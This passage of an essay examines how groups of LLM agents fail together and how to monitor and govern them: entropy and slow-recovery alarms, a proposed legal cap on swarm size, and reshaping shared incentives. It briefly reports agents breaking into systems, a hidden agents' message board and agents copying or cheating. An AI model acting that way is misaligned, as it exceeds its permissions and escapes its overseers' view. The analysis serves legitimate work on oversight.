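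Partitions resemble barriers that keep two streams of people apart. Suppose the company splits its agents into four groups of 25, each with its own log. If two groups get stuck in a rush, they send about 47 orders per round, which the interface can handle, but three groups overload it. But a rush starts more easily in a small group. A false notice that reaches 20 agents in the same group can start a lasting rush there, while the same notice would have no lasting effect if it reached 20 of 100 agents sharing one log. Partitions also don't protect against a notice that reaches every agent.

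### Alarms on falling disagreement

A crowd manager watches cameras for rising density. For agents, the most common proposal is to watch for falling disagreement, which researchers often measure as entropy:

entropy = −Σ (share choosing an option) × log₂(share choosing it)

With two options, entropy is 1 when the group is evenly split and 0 when everyone agrees. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* points out that low entropy can mean the agents have all adopted the same unsupported claim. It treats low entropy together with many unsupported claims as the danger sign.

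Entropy alone would be a poor alarm, as the example of the purchasing agents shows. On a normal day, 1 per cent of them place rush orders and the entropy is 0.08. It rises to 0.86 at the tipping point and falls to 0.33 in a full rush. The agents therefore disagree more as they approach the failure, and an alarm set to go off at low entropy would sound on a normal day and stop during the rush. The number of rush orders is a better signal, but it works only because the company knows which choice is dangerous.

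Any alarm also needs a rule for when to go off. *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (2026) computes a score for each agent and declares a collapse once the gap between the highest and lowest scores has stayed below 0.03 for five turns. Requiring five turns prevents false alarms from a single odd turn, but it delays confirmation by four turns. That delay would be only four seconds for agents that act every second, but 40 minutes for the purchasing agents.

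Similar agents can agree on the same mistake, so *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees* (2026) recommends that systems which stop work once their agents agree also measure diversity. The measurement depends on a program that converts text into numbers, and a poorly chosen program can make different wording look like different reasoning.

Other failures involve too little agreement. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found flawed group decisions in 2,677 records of failed work. The agents agreed too early or without checking in 1,913 of these records, and kept switching or splitting between answers in 834, with some records in both groups. An alarm triggered by falling disagreement would probably miss many of the 834.

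### Alarms on slow recovery

The other proposal comes from ecology and climate science. A system close to a tipping point often takes longer to recover from small disturbances. *Detecting Early Warning Signals by Tracing Supply Chain Disruptions* (2026) lists the usual indicators as longer recovery times, larger fluctuations and rising autocorrelation, which measures how closely each value resembles the one before.

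Zhang and colleagues measured autocorrelation in communities of AI agents and found values of 0.985 and 0.958 in the cases they compared. If these values describe consecutive simulated days, then in a simple model a disturbance takes 46 days to shrink by half at 0.985 and 16 days at 0.958. A difference between communities does not prove that an operator watching only one of them would have received a warning in time.

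For the purchasing agents, the warning would come late. Suppose repeated small prompt changes gradually shift their bias from waiting to ordering. The normal state disappears when the bias towards ordering reaches 0.27. The autocorrelation from one round to the next would develop as follows:

| Bias | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|
| 0.2 towards waiting | 0.07 |
| None | 0.17 |
| 0.2 towards ordering | 0.48 |
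| 0.25 towards ordering | 0.72 |

Most of the increase comes shortly before the tipping point. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that in systems with several interacting variables, the usual signals may appear only very close to that point. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports that, in real data, slow recovery gave beekeepers no usable warning that honey bee colonies would collapse.

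Slow recovery also gives no warning of a sudden shock. A false notice can push the purchasing agents into a lasting rush even on a day when they would have recovered quickly from any small disturbance. An alarm based on slow recovery is therefore useful mainly against gradual changes, and sudden shocks require a cap on orders.

### A ban on large swarms

All these tools assume that companies may run large groups of agents if they manage them well. Davenport, who co-wrote an early book on AI agents, argues instead that "large swarms of agents should be outlawed". Agents need a human who can follow what they do, and Davenport thinks this is possible with perhaps fewer than ten agents. Researchers at Google DeepMind hope that agents will monitor one another but, as Davenport notes, they admit that nobody has worked out how to do this.

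The argument about monitoring is serious because it doesn't depend on any particular theory of how swarms fail. Venues also have capacity limits that are simpler than the science behind them. But crowd managers watch density and flow rather than every visitor, and a person could likewise watch the number of rush orders from 100 agents. This works only for dangers that someone has thought to measure, and it would probably not have revealed the OpenAI agents' message board.

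A limit of ten agents would also miss some failures, since ten companies with ten purchasing agents each could overload the same supplier without breaking the law. It would forbid some successes too, such as the swarm of about 10,000 OpenAI agents that, according to Davenport, solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in mathematics. The incidents on Davenport's list, mostly break-ins by OpenAI's agents, show that large groups can do harm, but we would need to compare them with smaller groups to tell whether size was the cause.

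### Shaping the environment

In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) propose changing the conditions under which agents meet. They want people to invest as seriously in agents' shared incentives and conditions as in each model's behaviour. In their example, a hundred fishing boats receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten return with a full catch. If the harbour keeps rewarding those ten, fewer boats will turn back next time, even if their captains meant well at first.

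The purchasing example supports this view, because changing what the log counts made a lasting rush impossible without altering or removing any agents. The experiments on cheating also support it, since early warnings from honest agents reduced copying. But changing a shared environment requires someone with the authority to do so. The company controls its own log, whereas agents from many companies may interact in places that nobody governs.

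In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) expects that a few platforms will govern their own agents tightly and that nobody will be able to settle disputes between them. Baronchelli prefers an arrangement like that of financial markets, in which different institutions hold different powers. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* (2026) also looks to financial markets, along with autonomous vehicles and legal systems, for principles and thresholds to govern groups of agents.

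The two policies can be combined. A temporary limit on numbers makes sense where nobody has tested how a group behaves, as long as it applies to all the agents that share a resource, not just one owner's. An operator could then earn a higher limit by passing tests like those described above. For the purchasing agents, the supplier would have to take part, because only the supplier can count the rush orders from every company.
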